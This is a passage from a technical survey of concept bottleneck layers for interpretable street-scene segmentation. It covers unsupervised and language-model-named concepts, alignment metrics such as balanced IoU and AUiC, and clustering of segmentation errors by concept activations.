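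| Position | Channels | Entropy loss: softmax | Entropy loss: argmax | Annealing: softmax | Annealing: argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 73.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| after stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 74.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| after stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 75.7% | 32.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| after stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 76.0% | 25.8% | 75.8% | 75.5% |

Even the best network trained with the entropy loss loses half its score under argmax. The softmax columns alone would have made it look slightly better than annealing after stage 4, so the argmax test was essential.

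The penalty probably failed because it discourages small values without eliminating them. A channel with an output of 2% adds little to the penalty, and later layers can multiply it back to a useful size. Annealing shrinks such outputs to almost zero, except where two scores nearly tie. These ties may explain why the annealed networks after stage 3 still lose 1.4 to 1.9 points.

### How few channels remain

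Many channels in an annealed bottleneck never have the highest value at any location in the 500 validation images. The next table counts a channel as active if it has the highest value at least once, and all its scores were computed with the argmax in place.

| Position | Channels | PSPNet: active | PSPNet: mIoU | MS-OCRNet: active | MS-OCRNet: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | – | – | 77.6% | – | 79.6% |
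| after stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 33 | 71.7% | 17 | 76.0% |
| after stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 60 | 73.3% | 48 | 77.4% |
| after stage 4 | 1 × 50 | 18 | 72.4% | 12 | 75.9% |
| after stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 16 | 75.0% | 11 | 77.5% |
| after stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 14 | 75.5% | 20 | 77.3% |
| after stage 5 | 1 × 50 | – | – | 23 | 77.2% |
| after stage 5 | 2 × 10 | – | – | 17 | 77.4% |
| after stage 5 | 2 × 50 | – | – | 23 | 78.0% |
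| after the pyramid | 1 × 50 | 40 | 77.5% | – | – |
| after the pyramid | 2 × 10 | 19 | 75.4% | – | – |
| after the pyramid | 2 × 50 | 31 | 75.6% | – | – |

The most striking entry is the single bottleneck after PSPNet's pyramid, which replaces 4,096 numbers per location with a choice among 40 symbols and lowers the mIoU by only 0.1 points. Losch and colleagues also conclude that around 20 channels are enough to retain the full performance from stage 4 onwards. That conclusion is generous, because the networks with 11 to 23 active channels at those positions lose between 1.6 and 5.2 points, most of them a little over 2.

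Side-by-side bottlenecks help because their channels combine. Two bottlenecks with ten channels each can distinguish 10 × 10 = 100 cases, while a single bottleneck with the same 20 channels can distinguish only 20. This probably explains why, after stage 4 in PSPNet, a pair with 14 active channels scores 3.1 points higher than a single bottleneck with 18. A separate experiment tested different bottleneck sizes using smaller training batches, which lowered PSPNet's own score to 76.2%. Three bottlenecks of ten channels each preserved performance with the fewest total channels.

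The combinations have a drawback for the reader that the researchers don't dwell on. If "bicycle" corresponds to channel 3 of one bottleneck together with channel 7 of the other, the concept is again spread over several channels, although far fewer than before. Only a single bottleneck has just one active channel per location.

The USB does better than the supervised version late in the network but worse early on. Placed after PSPNet's pyramid, it reaches 77.5%, against 74.7% for the 70 named concepts, but after stage 4 its best score is 75.5%, against 77.4%. The differences in MS-OCRNet follow the same pattern but are smaller. Features near the output are already close to the 19 classes, so a few symbols can summarise them. Earlier features may depend on graded values that an on-or-off channel discards. Losch and colleagues suspect that early representations are hard to disentangle.

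### Someone still has to name the channels

The channels of a trained USB are numbered but not named. To see what each channel responded to, Losch and colleagues overlaid the activation maps of one MS-OCRNet bottleneck on street images. The 11th channel was active on roads and the 8th on buildings, and three others responded to people, riders, and bicycles or motorcycles. With only 17 active channels, checking them all by eye is feasible. But the channel order isn't fixed, so a second training run could put roads in a different channel, and someone would have to name the channels again. Checking the names properly also requires labelled images, though far fewer than training on concepts would.

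Most of these names are output classes, which is consistent with the alignment scores in the 2021 paper. This limits what a USB can explain. An engineer who looked up the misclassified beacon would probably find the "person" channel active, which is the uninformative result that the 2019 concept list was designed to avoid. The USB would still help locate the error, since an active "person" channel after stage 5 means the mistake occurred before that point. It can also show how the network organises its classes. Losch and colleagues point out that people and riders already have separate channels at stage 5, and suggest that telling them apart later from "person" and "bicycle" alone would be harder.

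### Concept lists written by a language model

The other way to avoid drawing labels is to keep the named concepts and let pretrained models supply both the names and the labels. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the recipe that many later systems follow. They asked GPT-3, a language model, three things about each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. CLIP then scored how well each concept $t_j$ fits each training image $x_i$:

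$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, which turn a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers that can be compared to score how well the two match. A linear layer on top of an existing network learns to reproduce these scores, with one channel per concept. The training objective standardises each concept's scores and cubes them, so an image three standard deviations above the average has a value of 27 instead of 3. This gives extra weight to the images in which CLIP detects the concept most clearly. A final linear layer predicts the class from about 25 to 35 concepts.

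The researchers pruned GPT-3's concept lists heavily, removing phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to the class names, concepts that CLIP hardly found in the training images, and concepts that the new layer could not reproduce well.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Same network, sparse final layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
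| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Oikarinen and colleagues compare their model mainly with the sparse network, which beats it on two of the five datasets. Their model scores 2.4 to 5.0 points lower than the ordinary network. It does save labour, since training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. The GPT-3 concepts did far better on the bird dataset than an earlier model that used an expert's list and reached 59.6%.

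On ImageNet, however, the layer is hardly a bottleneck, because it replaces 2,048 channels with 4,505 concepts. Each channel also learns to match CLIP's scores for a concept, including CLIP's mistakes. Some concept phrases describe things a photograph can't show. Benou and Riklin Raviv, who reused this procedure for their concept maps, corrected the misclassified traffic light partly by raising the value of "the ability to change color". That channel must respond to something that accompanies the ability, perhaps just the look of a traffic light.

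Oikarinen and colleagues give each concept one value for the whole image. Benou and Riklin Raviv use concept maps, which also show where each concept appears. With a sparse final layer, the maps also raise ImageNet accuracy from 72.0% to 75.3%. When used to separate the main object from its background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, they reached an mIoU of 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best of six heat-map methods. This test used the class names as concepts, so it provides little evidence about whether a map for "a flashing light" covers the right pixels. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also aims to tie concepts to the right regions. It takes its concepts from GPT-4o, with entries such as "black beak" and "rounded head" that combine a part with an attribute.

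### Finding concepts first and naming them later

A language model that has never seen the training images may list concepts that don't vary across those images, or that the image encoder can't distinguish. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) makes this objection and instead finds the concepts before naming them. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract recurring patterns from CLIP's image features, collects the images in which each pattern is strongest, and asks a multimodal language model to summarise what those images have in common.

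Wittenmayer and colleagues need no such model, but their closest-word lookup worked only for general concepts. To name finer ones, they use patterns that occur together. If "turtle" is active almost everywhere that another pattern is, they treat "turtle" as its parent and add the parent's direction before looking up the word, which could then be "turtle shell". Annotators' own descriptions were closer to the resulting names than to names drawn at random. This is a weak test, because a name can be closer than a random one and still be wrong about the detail an engineer needs.

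Thousands of patterns are also too many for people to check. *AnyBottle*, from the same institute as the original semantic bottlenecks, starts from a pool of this kind and keeps only what a task requires. It first trains an opaque classifier, the teacher, on the features of a frozen network. A simple linear classifier, the student, then has to match the teacher using a growing set of concepts. Each round of selection works as follows:

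1. Find the images on which the student deviates most from the teacher.
2. Find the regions in them that the teacher relies on and the student does not.
3. Among the concepts active in those regions, add the one that best explains the remaining deviation.

For step 3, let $R$ be the teacher's outputs minus the part that the concepts chosen so far can reproduce by linear regression, and let $c_j$ be the activations of candidate $j$ over all images. Up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the candidate's score is

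$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

A concept scores highly if it is active on the images where something is missing. The score is divided by the concept's overall size so that large values alone don't produce a high score. In one run on ten everyday classes, the 11th round added a toothed-chain pattern that improved the recognition of chainsaws.

The final classifier trains on randomly shortened versions of the list that always keep the concepts chosen first, so it can stop early on easy images. Two concepts were enough for over 90% confidence on a gorilla, while a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%.

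On six image datasets, the method matches the teacher's accuracy or comes within about two points of it. On five of them, it needs 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using all the active patterns in the pool. The exception is skin lesions, where reaching even 90% of the final accuracy takes 135 concepts. Replacing guided selection with random selection raises the average number of concepts from 145 to 231 and widens the accuracy gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

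Naming the concepts is the last step. An automated agent can test a proposed name by generating or editing images, for example to see whether a concept depends on colour or shape. Stammer and his co-authors still want a person to check the result, and they list verifying the names as future work. They also warn that the student copies the teacher's shortcuts. If a teacher recognised people at roadworks by their orange clothing, a faithful student would also select an orange pattern, though a short list of concepts would make this easier to notice.

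### What has been tried on roads

Of these methods, the USB has the most direct evidence for street scenes, because Losch and colleagues tested its segmentation on Cityscapes at several positions in two host networks. Wittenmayer and colleagues also tested their concept layer on Cityscapes, where a variant that computes concepts for individual pixels scored 38.1%, against 39.1% without the layer. But they tested their concept names on general photographs.

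The evidence for concept lists written by language models comes from images of birds, indoor and outdoor scenes, and everyday objects. *AnyBottle* adds dogs, machines, flowers and skin lesions. Even the traffic light mistaken for a parking meter is in an ImageNet photograph. All these classifiers give one label per image, so their results don't show how much accuracy a street segmenter would lose. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applies a concept bottleneck to real driving video, but it predicts steering angles and distances instead of labelling pixels.

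Road scenes may also require concepts that the usual lists miss. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) examines four: presence, count, position relative to another object, and orientation. For each one, the researchers built sets of traffic images that differ only in that concept, to test whether a model's internal features register the difference. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient for understanding a traffic scene. A channel for "pedestrian" covers only presence. To represent a pedestrian turning towards the road, a language-guided bottleneck would need that phrase on its list and a vision-language model that can tell left from right.

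## Measuring whether a channel matches its concept

Researchers name the channels of a supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB) before training and those of an unsupervised one (USB) afterwards. In both cases the name can be wrong. For example, a channel named "skin" might respond to anything pinkish, and the segmentation scores wouldn't reveal this because they measure only the accuracy of the final labels. Checking a name requires images in which people have marked the concept and a rule for comparing their marks with the channel's activations.

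### Network Dissection's rule

Bau and colleagues treat every channel as a small segmentation network for a single concept. Their procedure for channel $k$ is:

1. Run the network on all images of Broden, their labelled collection, and record the channel's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the pixels that reach $T_k$.
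4. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and those labelled with concept $c$, summing the pixel counts over the images before dividing.
5. Assign the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

Broden has 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. The score of a layer is the number of different concepts that its channels match.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even their best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues point out that other cut-offs change the number of matches but leave the ranking of networks stable. That is a fair defence for comparing networks, but it is less help to an engineer checking whether a particular channel matches its concept.

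The 0.5% share is better justified, because *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports results for other shares. With a larger share, channels matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, two channels that responded most strongly to paintings and to horses, respectively, were both labelled "brown". With a smaller share, some object concepts disappeared.

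But a fixed share also limits the IoU that a channel can reach. If the marked pixels make up 0.5% of the total and the concept covers a share $q$, the best possible IoU is

$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(q,\,0.005)}{\max(q,\,0.005)}.$$

Even a flawless channel can't score above 0.02 for a concept that covers 0.01% of the pixels, since at least 49 of every 50 pixels it marks are wrong. For a concept that covers 20%, the limit is 0.025. By this arithmetic, no concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of the pixels can pass the 0.04 cut-off. The real limits differ somewhat because the method compares only images that have labels of the concept's type, but small parts such as car mirrors are still at a clear disadvantage.

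The outputs of a USB cause a different problem. Suppose its channel for roads outputs 1 at 30% of locations and 0 elsewhere. No threshold leaves exactly 0.5% of the activations above it. The closest is 1, but no activation exceeds 1, so the marked region is empty. Losch and colleagues saw this effect in a PSPNet with a USB after stage 4, where Network Dissection's default settings matched 4 of 25 channels to a concept and their own method matched 20. However, the formula that Bau and colleagues printed also marks pixels equal to the threshold, which would keep every location with a 1, so some of the failure may come from the implementation rather than the rule.

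### Balanced IoU

Losch and colleagues wanted a score that runs from 0 to 1, works for any kind of channel output and doesn't depend on the size of the concept. Plain IoU does depend on size, because the same number of wrong pixels lowers it more for a small region. If a label covers two pixels and the channel misses one of them and marks one pixel outside the label, the IoU is 1/3. With the same two errors on a 200-pixel label, it is 199/201, or about 0.99.

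Their remedy is to average the concept's IoU with that of its complement, meaning everything that is not the concept:

$$B = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

TN is the number of pixels that neither the channel nor the annotators marked. All four counts are sums over the whole dataset. The researchers call $B$ "mIoU", but that term usually means the average IoU over segmentation classes, so "balanced IoU" is a clearer name.

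Because the sums cover the whole dataset, images without the concept count too. If a channel called "skin" responds to a beacon on an empty street, the mistake adds to FP and lowers the score.

The threshold is no longer fixed at 0.5%. For every pair of channel and concept, the method searches for the threshold that gives the highest $B$. Take 10,000 pixels, 100 of which show hair:

| Threshold | Hair pixels marked | Other pixels marked | IoU of hair | IoU of complement | Balanced IoU |
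|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above every activation | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| high | 30 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| medium | 60 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| low | 90 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| below every activation | 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.005 |

The medium threshold gives the highest score, so this channel scores 0.71 for hair. The search then repeats this for every other concept and assigns the channel the single concept with the highest score. Several channels can have the same concept.

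### From channels to a score for the layer

A layer score that simply counted the channels above some cut-off would depend on that cut-off. Network Dissection would treat a layer whose channels all had an IoU of 0.05 as fully matched. Losch and colleagues instead use every cut-off $\xi$ from 0.5 to 1, and the area under the resulting curve gives the score its name, area under the inspectability curve (AUiC):

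$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[B_k \ge \xi]\,d\xi$$

$K$ is the number of channels and $B_k$ is the best balanced IoU of channel $k$. The bracket is 1 if the channel reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The factor 2 compensates for the interval being only half a unit long.

The integral is simpler than it looks. A channel with $B_k = 0.85$ contributes 1 at every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.85 and 0 beyond that, so its own integral is 0.35, the distance from 0.5 to its score. A channel below 0.5 contributes nothing. Hence

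$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;B_k - 0.5).$$

For a layer with three channels:

| Channel | Best balanced IoU | Amount above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| second | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| third | 0.499 | 0 |

The amounts add up to 0.45, and 2/3 of that is 0.30. The curve gives the same answer. Two of the three channels pass every cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6, and one passes every cut-off between 0.6 and 0.85, so the area under the curve is 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.15. Doubling that gives 0.30.

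Three channels at 0.65 would also give 0.30, but an engineer would probably prefer the first layer because it has one reliable channel. The individual scores therefore matter as well as the average.

### What a score of 0.55 means

A channel can score a balanced IoU of almost 0.5 without detecting any of its concept. In the hair example, an empty mask, which marks no pixels, scored 0.495 because nearly all pixels are not hair and the mask classified those correctly. For a concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels, an empty mask scores 0.4995. AUiC therefore starts counting at 0.5.

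Substituting the two IoUs into a channel's contribution gives

$$2\,(B_k - 0.5) = \text{IoU} + \text{IoU}_{\text{complement}} - 1.$$

The complement's IoU can't exceed 1, so the contribution is never larger than the concept's plain IoU, and the two are nearly equal when the concept is rare and few pixels are marked. An AUiC of 0.2 therefore means that the channels' average plain IoU with their best concepts is at least 0.2.

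Losch and colleagues illustrate the advantage of balanced IoU with four channels of the 70-concept PSPNet whose bottleneck comes after the pyramid. The table lists the two best concepts under each score.

| Trained concept | Plain IoU | Balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|
| person's hair | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 | person 0.57, hair 0.55 |
| lamp shade | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 |
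| person's foot | torso 0.07, black 0.05 | person 0.53, foot 0.53 |
| wood | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 |

They attribute the wrong matches on the left to size. "Painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per image, while "hair" covers only 93.8. The matches on the right are more sensible.

However, 0.55 for hair is a modest result. If the complement's IoU is close to 1, as is normal for something so small, hair's plain IoU is about 0.1. For feet and wood it could be as low as 0.06. These channels respond to their concepts but outline them poorly.

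The same arithmetic shows that the two columns differ in more than the formula. A balanced IoU of 0.55 requires a plain IoU of at least 0.09, even allowing for rounding, and that would have beaten the 0.07 listed for torso. For lamp shades, the plain IoU would be at least 0.15, but the listed value is also 0.07. The left column must have been computed with different thresholds or a different way of averaging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

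The hair channel also has a slightly higher balanced IoU with whole people than with hair, even though Losch and colleagues deliberately left "person" out of the 70 concepts. This mismatch doesn't lower the channel's AUiC, which is based on the best-matching concept, whether or not the channel was trained for it. An engineer can check whether the name fits by comparing the balanced IoU for the named concept, here 0.55, with the best one.

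### Does balancing make the score too forgiving?

Scores that reward a channel for staying inactive on the many pixels where the concept is absent can hide errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this problem by corrupting the concept labels in two ways, each of which should lower a usable score. One test removed half of the positive labels at random, and the other doubled the number of positive labels by adding false ones.

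Plain IoU, correlation and three other metrics passed. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, dropped in nearly all cases when labels were missing but in only 54% when there were extra labels. The researchers found that most failures came from rare concepts, and engineers have to deal with such concepts, including wheels, mirrors and hands.

Balanced IoU was not among the 18, but its test results can be calculated for a perfect channel. If the concept covers 1% of the pixels and extra labels double that, plain IoU falls from 1 to 0.50, balanced IoU to 0.745 and balanced accuracy only to 0.995. Removing half the labels instead lowers balanced IoU to 0.747. Balanced IoU therefore falls about half as much as plain IoU, and this barely changes for rarer concepts, so it resembles balanced accuracy mostly in name. Real channels are noisier and could behave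 differently.

A more serious weakness is that AUiC uses the same images to choose the threshold and concept and to compute the score. The best of many thresholds and concepts will look good partly by luck. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find an explanation and to evaluate it. Adding this to AUiC would be simple but would require more labelled images. Correlation, which performed best of their scores on channels with known meanings, needs no threshold.

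### Street images with labelled parts

To test the channels on street images, Losch and colleagues made their own labelled set, Cityscapes-Parts. They picked 100 Cityscapes images at random, leaving out those from the withheld test, and labelled them densely with 40 concepts. Among these are:

- head, torso, arm and leg of a person
- wheel, window, headlight, mirror and steering control of a vehicle
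- door, window, wall, stairs and roof of a building
- the face of a traffic sign, and the case and lamp of a traffic light
- road markings, plain road and cobbled road

All but three concepts appear in more than ten images. That is enough to test wheels or windows, but the scores for the rarest parts depend on a few examples.

The set contains no materials, so it can't test the channels for glass, metal or skin on real streets. One of these channels produced the strong "skin" response at the misclassified beacon, and the only evidence of its general quality comes from Broden's photographs.

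The list of concepts also lacks eyes, ears and backs. In an MS-OCRNet with an SSB after stage 5, the method matched the eye and ear channels to "head" and the back channel to "torso", the nearest concepts available. It also matched the channel trained on arms to "torso", although "arm" was on the list. Network Dissection's thresholds gave worse matches, assigning the eye and back channels to "leg".

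### Alignment by dataset

The researchers compared the host networks, SSBs and USBs using three sets of labels: 729 concepts from Broden, Cityscapes-Parts, and the 19 Cityscapes classes.

On Broden, the SSBs had the highest AUiC at every position. In the late layers they reached 0.2, compared with under 0.05 in the host networks, but an average channel still matches its concept only loosely. The test images were also similar to the training images, because Broden draws on the same part and material collections as Broden+, which supplied the training labels.

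On the Cityscapes classes, the USBs had a much higher AUiC than the host networks. It was nearly 0.6 compared with 0.05 after stage 4, and 0.6 compared with 0.1 after stage 5 or the pyramid. The USB channels come close to segmenting whole classes, as one would expect from a layer trained only on class labels.

Different networks achieve the highest alignment and the best segmentation. For each position, the researchers picked the USB with the best balance between segmentation mIoU and AUiC. After stage 4, they chose the single bottleneck with 50 channels, which had the lowest mIoU of the USBs at that position in both host networks. After PSPNet's pyramid, they chose a pair of ten-channel bottlenecks rather than the single bottleneck that nearly matched the host network. The AUiC scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used AUiC to help choose which networks to report.

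On street parts, SSBs again beat the host networks at every position. In an earlier test by Losch and colleagues, with 11 coarsely labelled images and 38 concepts, alignment improved from under 0.1 to over 0.3, both after block 4 and after the pyramid. In the 2021 work, they also coloured the 20 best-aligned channels of each MS-OCRNet layer on street images. After stage 4, the SSB maps were only slightly more coherent than the host network's. After stage 5, the SSB maps separated car wheels from bicycle wheels, and legs from torsos.

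After stage 3, only the SSBs had better alignment than the host networks. The USBs did no better than ordinary layers, even though their channels output only 0 or 1. Forcing one active channel per location is therefore not enough to produce recognisable concepts. Losch and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

AUiC divides by the number of channels, which complicates comparisons between layers of different widths. A layer of 4,096 channels with 70 excellent ones would score close to 0, while the 70 alone would score close to 1. This is reasonable if someone has to read the whole layer, but part of the gain comes from having fewer channels. Network Dissection has the opposite bias, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a larger network has more chances to match a new concept.

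AUiC doesn't measure variety either, so fifty channels that all marked roads perfectly would score 1. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) addresses this by counting distinct concepts, as Network Dissection does, while keeping AUiC's independence from any particular cut-off.

Wittenmayer and colleagues start from the labels instead. For each label, their consistency score uses the one concept whose maps fit it best on average, so a missing concept lowers the score. But it uses only images in which the concept and the label both occur, so a "skin" response on a street without people would lower AUiC but not the consistency score.

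### Stability

AUiC uses the best threshold, but an engineer looking at a map of raw activations doesn't know what that threshold is. Losch and colleagues therefore also measure how much the match depends on it. They average the balanced IoU of each channel over its whole range of thresholds, keeping the assigned concept. Call this average $\Lambda_k$. After the same simplification as for AUiC, the stability of the layer is

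$$S = \frac{\sum_k \max(0,\;\Lambda_k - 0.5)}{\sum_k \max(0,\;B_k - 0.5)}.$$

If each of the five thresholds in the hair example stood for a fifth of the range, the channel's average score would be 0.48, and it would add nothing to the numerator despite its best score of 0.71. A channel that outputs only 0 or 1 gives the same mask at every threshold between 0 and 1, so its average equals its best score.

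The researchers also tested a plain bottleneck without concept labels or annealing. The values are averages over the three sets of labels.

| Position | Host network | Plain bottleneck | SSB | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after stage 3 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.938 |
| after stage 4 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.945 |
| after the pyramid | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.947 |

The USB's advantage comes almost entirely from its on-or-off output. After stage 3, its stability is still 0.938 even though its channels align with concepts no better than the host network's, so high stability does not show that a channel is meaningful. In an SSB, a channel's low values often cover things other than its concept, so a moderate "skin" value on a beacon is weaker evidence of an unusual error than one would expect from the channel's name.

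The plain bottleneck shows that narrowing a layer doesn't help by itself. Adding a softmax to the SSB doubled its stability to 0.20 but cut its AUiC by two thirds, to 0.07.

### Overlap with a concept and use of it

AUiC uses only the channel's activations and the concept labels, so it doesn't measure how later layers use the channel. Setting every later-layer weight applied to the "skin" channel to zero might completely change the segmentation but would leave AUiC the same. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection against Network Dissection, arguing that overlap doesn't show whether a unit plays the concept's role in the network or what would happen if the unit were removed.

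The score also misses any other information the channel carries, known as leakage, because thresholding discards the exact values. For example, one "skin" channel might output 3 on skin and 0 everywhere else, while another does the same but outputs 1 on traffic signs. At a threshold of 2 they produce identical masks, so they have the same balanced IoU for skin, which could be a perfect 1. The later layers receive the values before thresholding and could use the second channel to find signs. Stability would be lower for the second channel, but random noise at low activations would reduce it in the same way.

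## Tracing errors and estimating confidence from the concepts

AUiC rates a layer over a whole collection of images, but an engineer investigating a mislabelled beacon needs to know which concepts were active at that spot and whether the network makes the same mistake elsewhere. Losch and colleagues approached this in 2019 by grouping a network's errors by their concept values, using the 70-concept network with the bottleneck after the pyramid.

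### Grouping errors by their concepts

The samples came from the 500 validation images and from 20,000 further Cityscapes images that have only coarse labels. The researchers removed very small errors and the borders of regions. For each remaining sample, they averaged the concept values over the classifier's window $W$ of 3 by 3 locations:

$$s = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{p \in W} c_p$$

This reduces 630 numbers to 70. They justify it by noting that neighbouring values are highly correlated.

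Agglomerative clustering starts with every sample as its own cluster and keeps merging two clusters until only one is left. With Ward linkage, the next merger is always the one with the lowest cost,

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of samples in a cluster and $\mu$ their mean. Merging two single samples at a distance of 2 costs 2, but merging two clusters of 50 samples whose means are equally far apart costs 100. Large groups with different concept values therefore stay separate until late in the process.

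The mergers form a tree. The researchers searched it from the top down, stopping at each cluster that had at most 150 samples and in which at least 90% of the samples shared the same outcome, such as a correct or a wrong prediction. They chose these limits because the resulting error clusters looked most coherent to them.

They used the nearest cluster of correct predictions for the true class as a reference. For the beacon, this is the nearest cluster of correctly recognised traffic signs. They could instead have computed the smallest change to the concept values that corrects the label, but such a change may be an adversarial example, which flips the label without corresponding to anything real.

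To plot the results, they standardised each channel,

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - m_k}{\sigma_k},$$

with its mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over the validation samples. They describe this step for the plots but not for the clustering. If the clustering used raw values, channels with a wide range would dominate the distances, and a telling difference in "skin" might be too small to separate two clusters.

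### A beacon, a person between cars and a person in a doorway

The beacon error belongs to a cluster of 41 samples from three images. Its value for "skin" is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, probably because of the beacon's colour, and "foot" and "leg" are also high. Losch and colleagues call this pattern a misinterpretation of image features.

The beacon's value, four standard deviations above the mean, is unusual for a street but would not be for a face, because skin is rare on streets. If an ideal channel output 1 on the 1% of locations that show skin and 0 elsewhere, real skin would be almost 10 standard deviations above the mean.

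The engineer learns that the later layers received evidence for a person and labelled it accordingly, so the mistake happened earlier. Possible remedies include adding beacons labelled "plastic" to the concept training data, varying the colours in that data, or adding parts of traffic signs to the concept list. The fault may lie in the added concept layer rather than in PSPNet, because that layer learned "skin" from photographs that mostly don't resemble streets. Running the original PSPNet on the three images could quickly check this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

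In another cluster, with 101 samples from nine images, the network labels a person standing between cars as "car". The evidence for a person is clear, but the evidence for a car is stronger. In the nearest correct cluster, the evidence for a person is stronger. The network assigns the wrong label with high confidence, with a softmax margin (the gap between its two highest class probabilities) of 0.957 to 0.993 in the three samples shown.

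Here the engineer learns that the network did detect the person. Losch and colleagues say the car evidence spread from the immediate surroundings. The layers before the bottleneck could have spread it, since the pyramid combines information from large regions, or the classifier could have weighed the evidence badly. The averaging may also exaggerate the conflict. Suppose six of the nine locations show the person, with a "leg" value of 3 and no car evidence, and the other three show a car, with a "door" value of 9. The averages are 2 for "leg" and 3 for "door", although no single location has evidence for both. The classifier receives the values for all nine locations, so it could tell them apart.

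An engineer should therefore look at each location before choosing a fix. If "car door" is high on the person's legs, the earlier layers need finer features or more training images of people between vehicles. If it is high only next to the legs, retraining the layers after the bottleneck takes fewer resources.

In the third error, the network labels a person in a doorway as "building". The person is clearly visible, but the channels for leg, foot and torso hardly respond. Losch and colleagues found such missing evidence mostly in dark or blurry regions. This cluster has 12 samples, all from one image. The margin in one sample is 0.110, low enough to have served as a warning, but in two others it is 0.989 and 0.996.

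If the evidence is missing from the concepts, changing the classifier won't help much. But the engineer still can't tell whether the earlier layers lost the legs or represent them in a form that the linear concept layer can't read. The researchers suggest placing bottlenecks at several depths to see where the evidence disappears. If only the concept layer fails, better concept labels might be enough. If the earlier layers fail, they need training on more images of people in poor light or partly hidden. Because those layers are frozen when the bottleneck is built, the engineer would then have to rebuild it from the start.

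### How much the clusters prove

The appendix of the 2019 paper gives statistics for three classes:

| | Person | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| samples | 236,346 | 369,136 | 215,640 |
| errors among them | 36,326 | 169,116 | 39,240 |
| error clusters with more than 2 samples | 1,105 | 2,833 | 855 |
| average samples per cluster | 31.9 | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| average images per cluster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

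The last row matters most. Clusters average 1.3 images, so roughly two thirds of them or more must come from a single image. Most clusters are therefore just neighbouring pixels of one mistake, and an engineer can't tell from them whether the mistake recurs. The beacon cluster, with three images, and the cluster of people between cars, with nine, are exceptions. The limit of 150 samples may contribute to the low average, since it splits any larger group.

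The table doesn't give error rates either. Subtracting the errors leaves exactly 200,020 correct samples for both person and car, which suggests the researchers capped the number of correct samples.

Losch and colleagues present a selection of errors and don't say how many of the clusters fit each pattern, and some errors could fit none of them. They expect that such patterns could lead to simple fail-safe systems, but they didn't try any remedy. They didn't add beacons to the training images to see whether the error went away. They also didn't lower the "skin" value on the beacon to see whether the label changed, although they did remove other concepts by hand.

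A more demanding test is to damage a network in a known place and see whether the analysis finds the damage. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, using a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes such as truck, ship and frog. They learned a linear map that translates the network's features into CLIP's. If CLIP recognises the photograph but not the translated features, they attribute the error to the encoder, the layers that extract features. If CLIP recognises both, they attribute it to the head, the final layer that picks the class. This distinction is close to the one between the doorway and the person between cars.

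Of 145 errors, they attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head. They then randomised a few weights:

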